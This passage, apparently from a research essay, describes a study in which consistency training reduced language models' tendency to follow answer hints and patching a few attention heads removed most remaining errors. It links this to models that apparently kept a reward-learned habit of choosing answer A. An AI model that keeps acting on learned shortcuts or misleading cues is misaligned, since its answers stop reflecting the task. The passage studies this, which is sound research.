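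A full test would also look inside the model, because a cue can lose much of its influence on answers while the model still uses the mechanism behind it. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models to resist hints such as "I believe the answer is B". The models then followed such hints less often, but still followed some. To find out why, the researchers replaced the activity of a few attention heads, which carry information from one part of a prompt to another, with activity recorded when there was no hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, whereas doing the same with randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%. Because the researchers changed the heads' activity, they did not have to assume that attention weights reveal what a model uses.

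The hints had no particular history of reward, so the result isn't evidence about reward's lasting effects. But the method would suit Mishra and colleagues' models. If the models that had recovered on maths still contained a working mechanism for choosing A, that could explain why some of them kept choosing it in other subjects.
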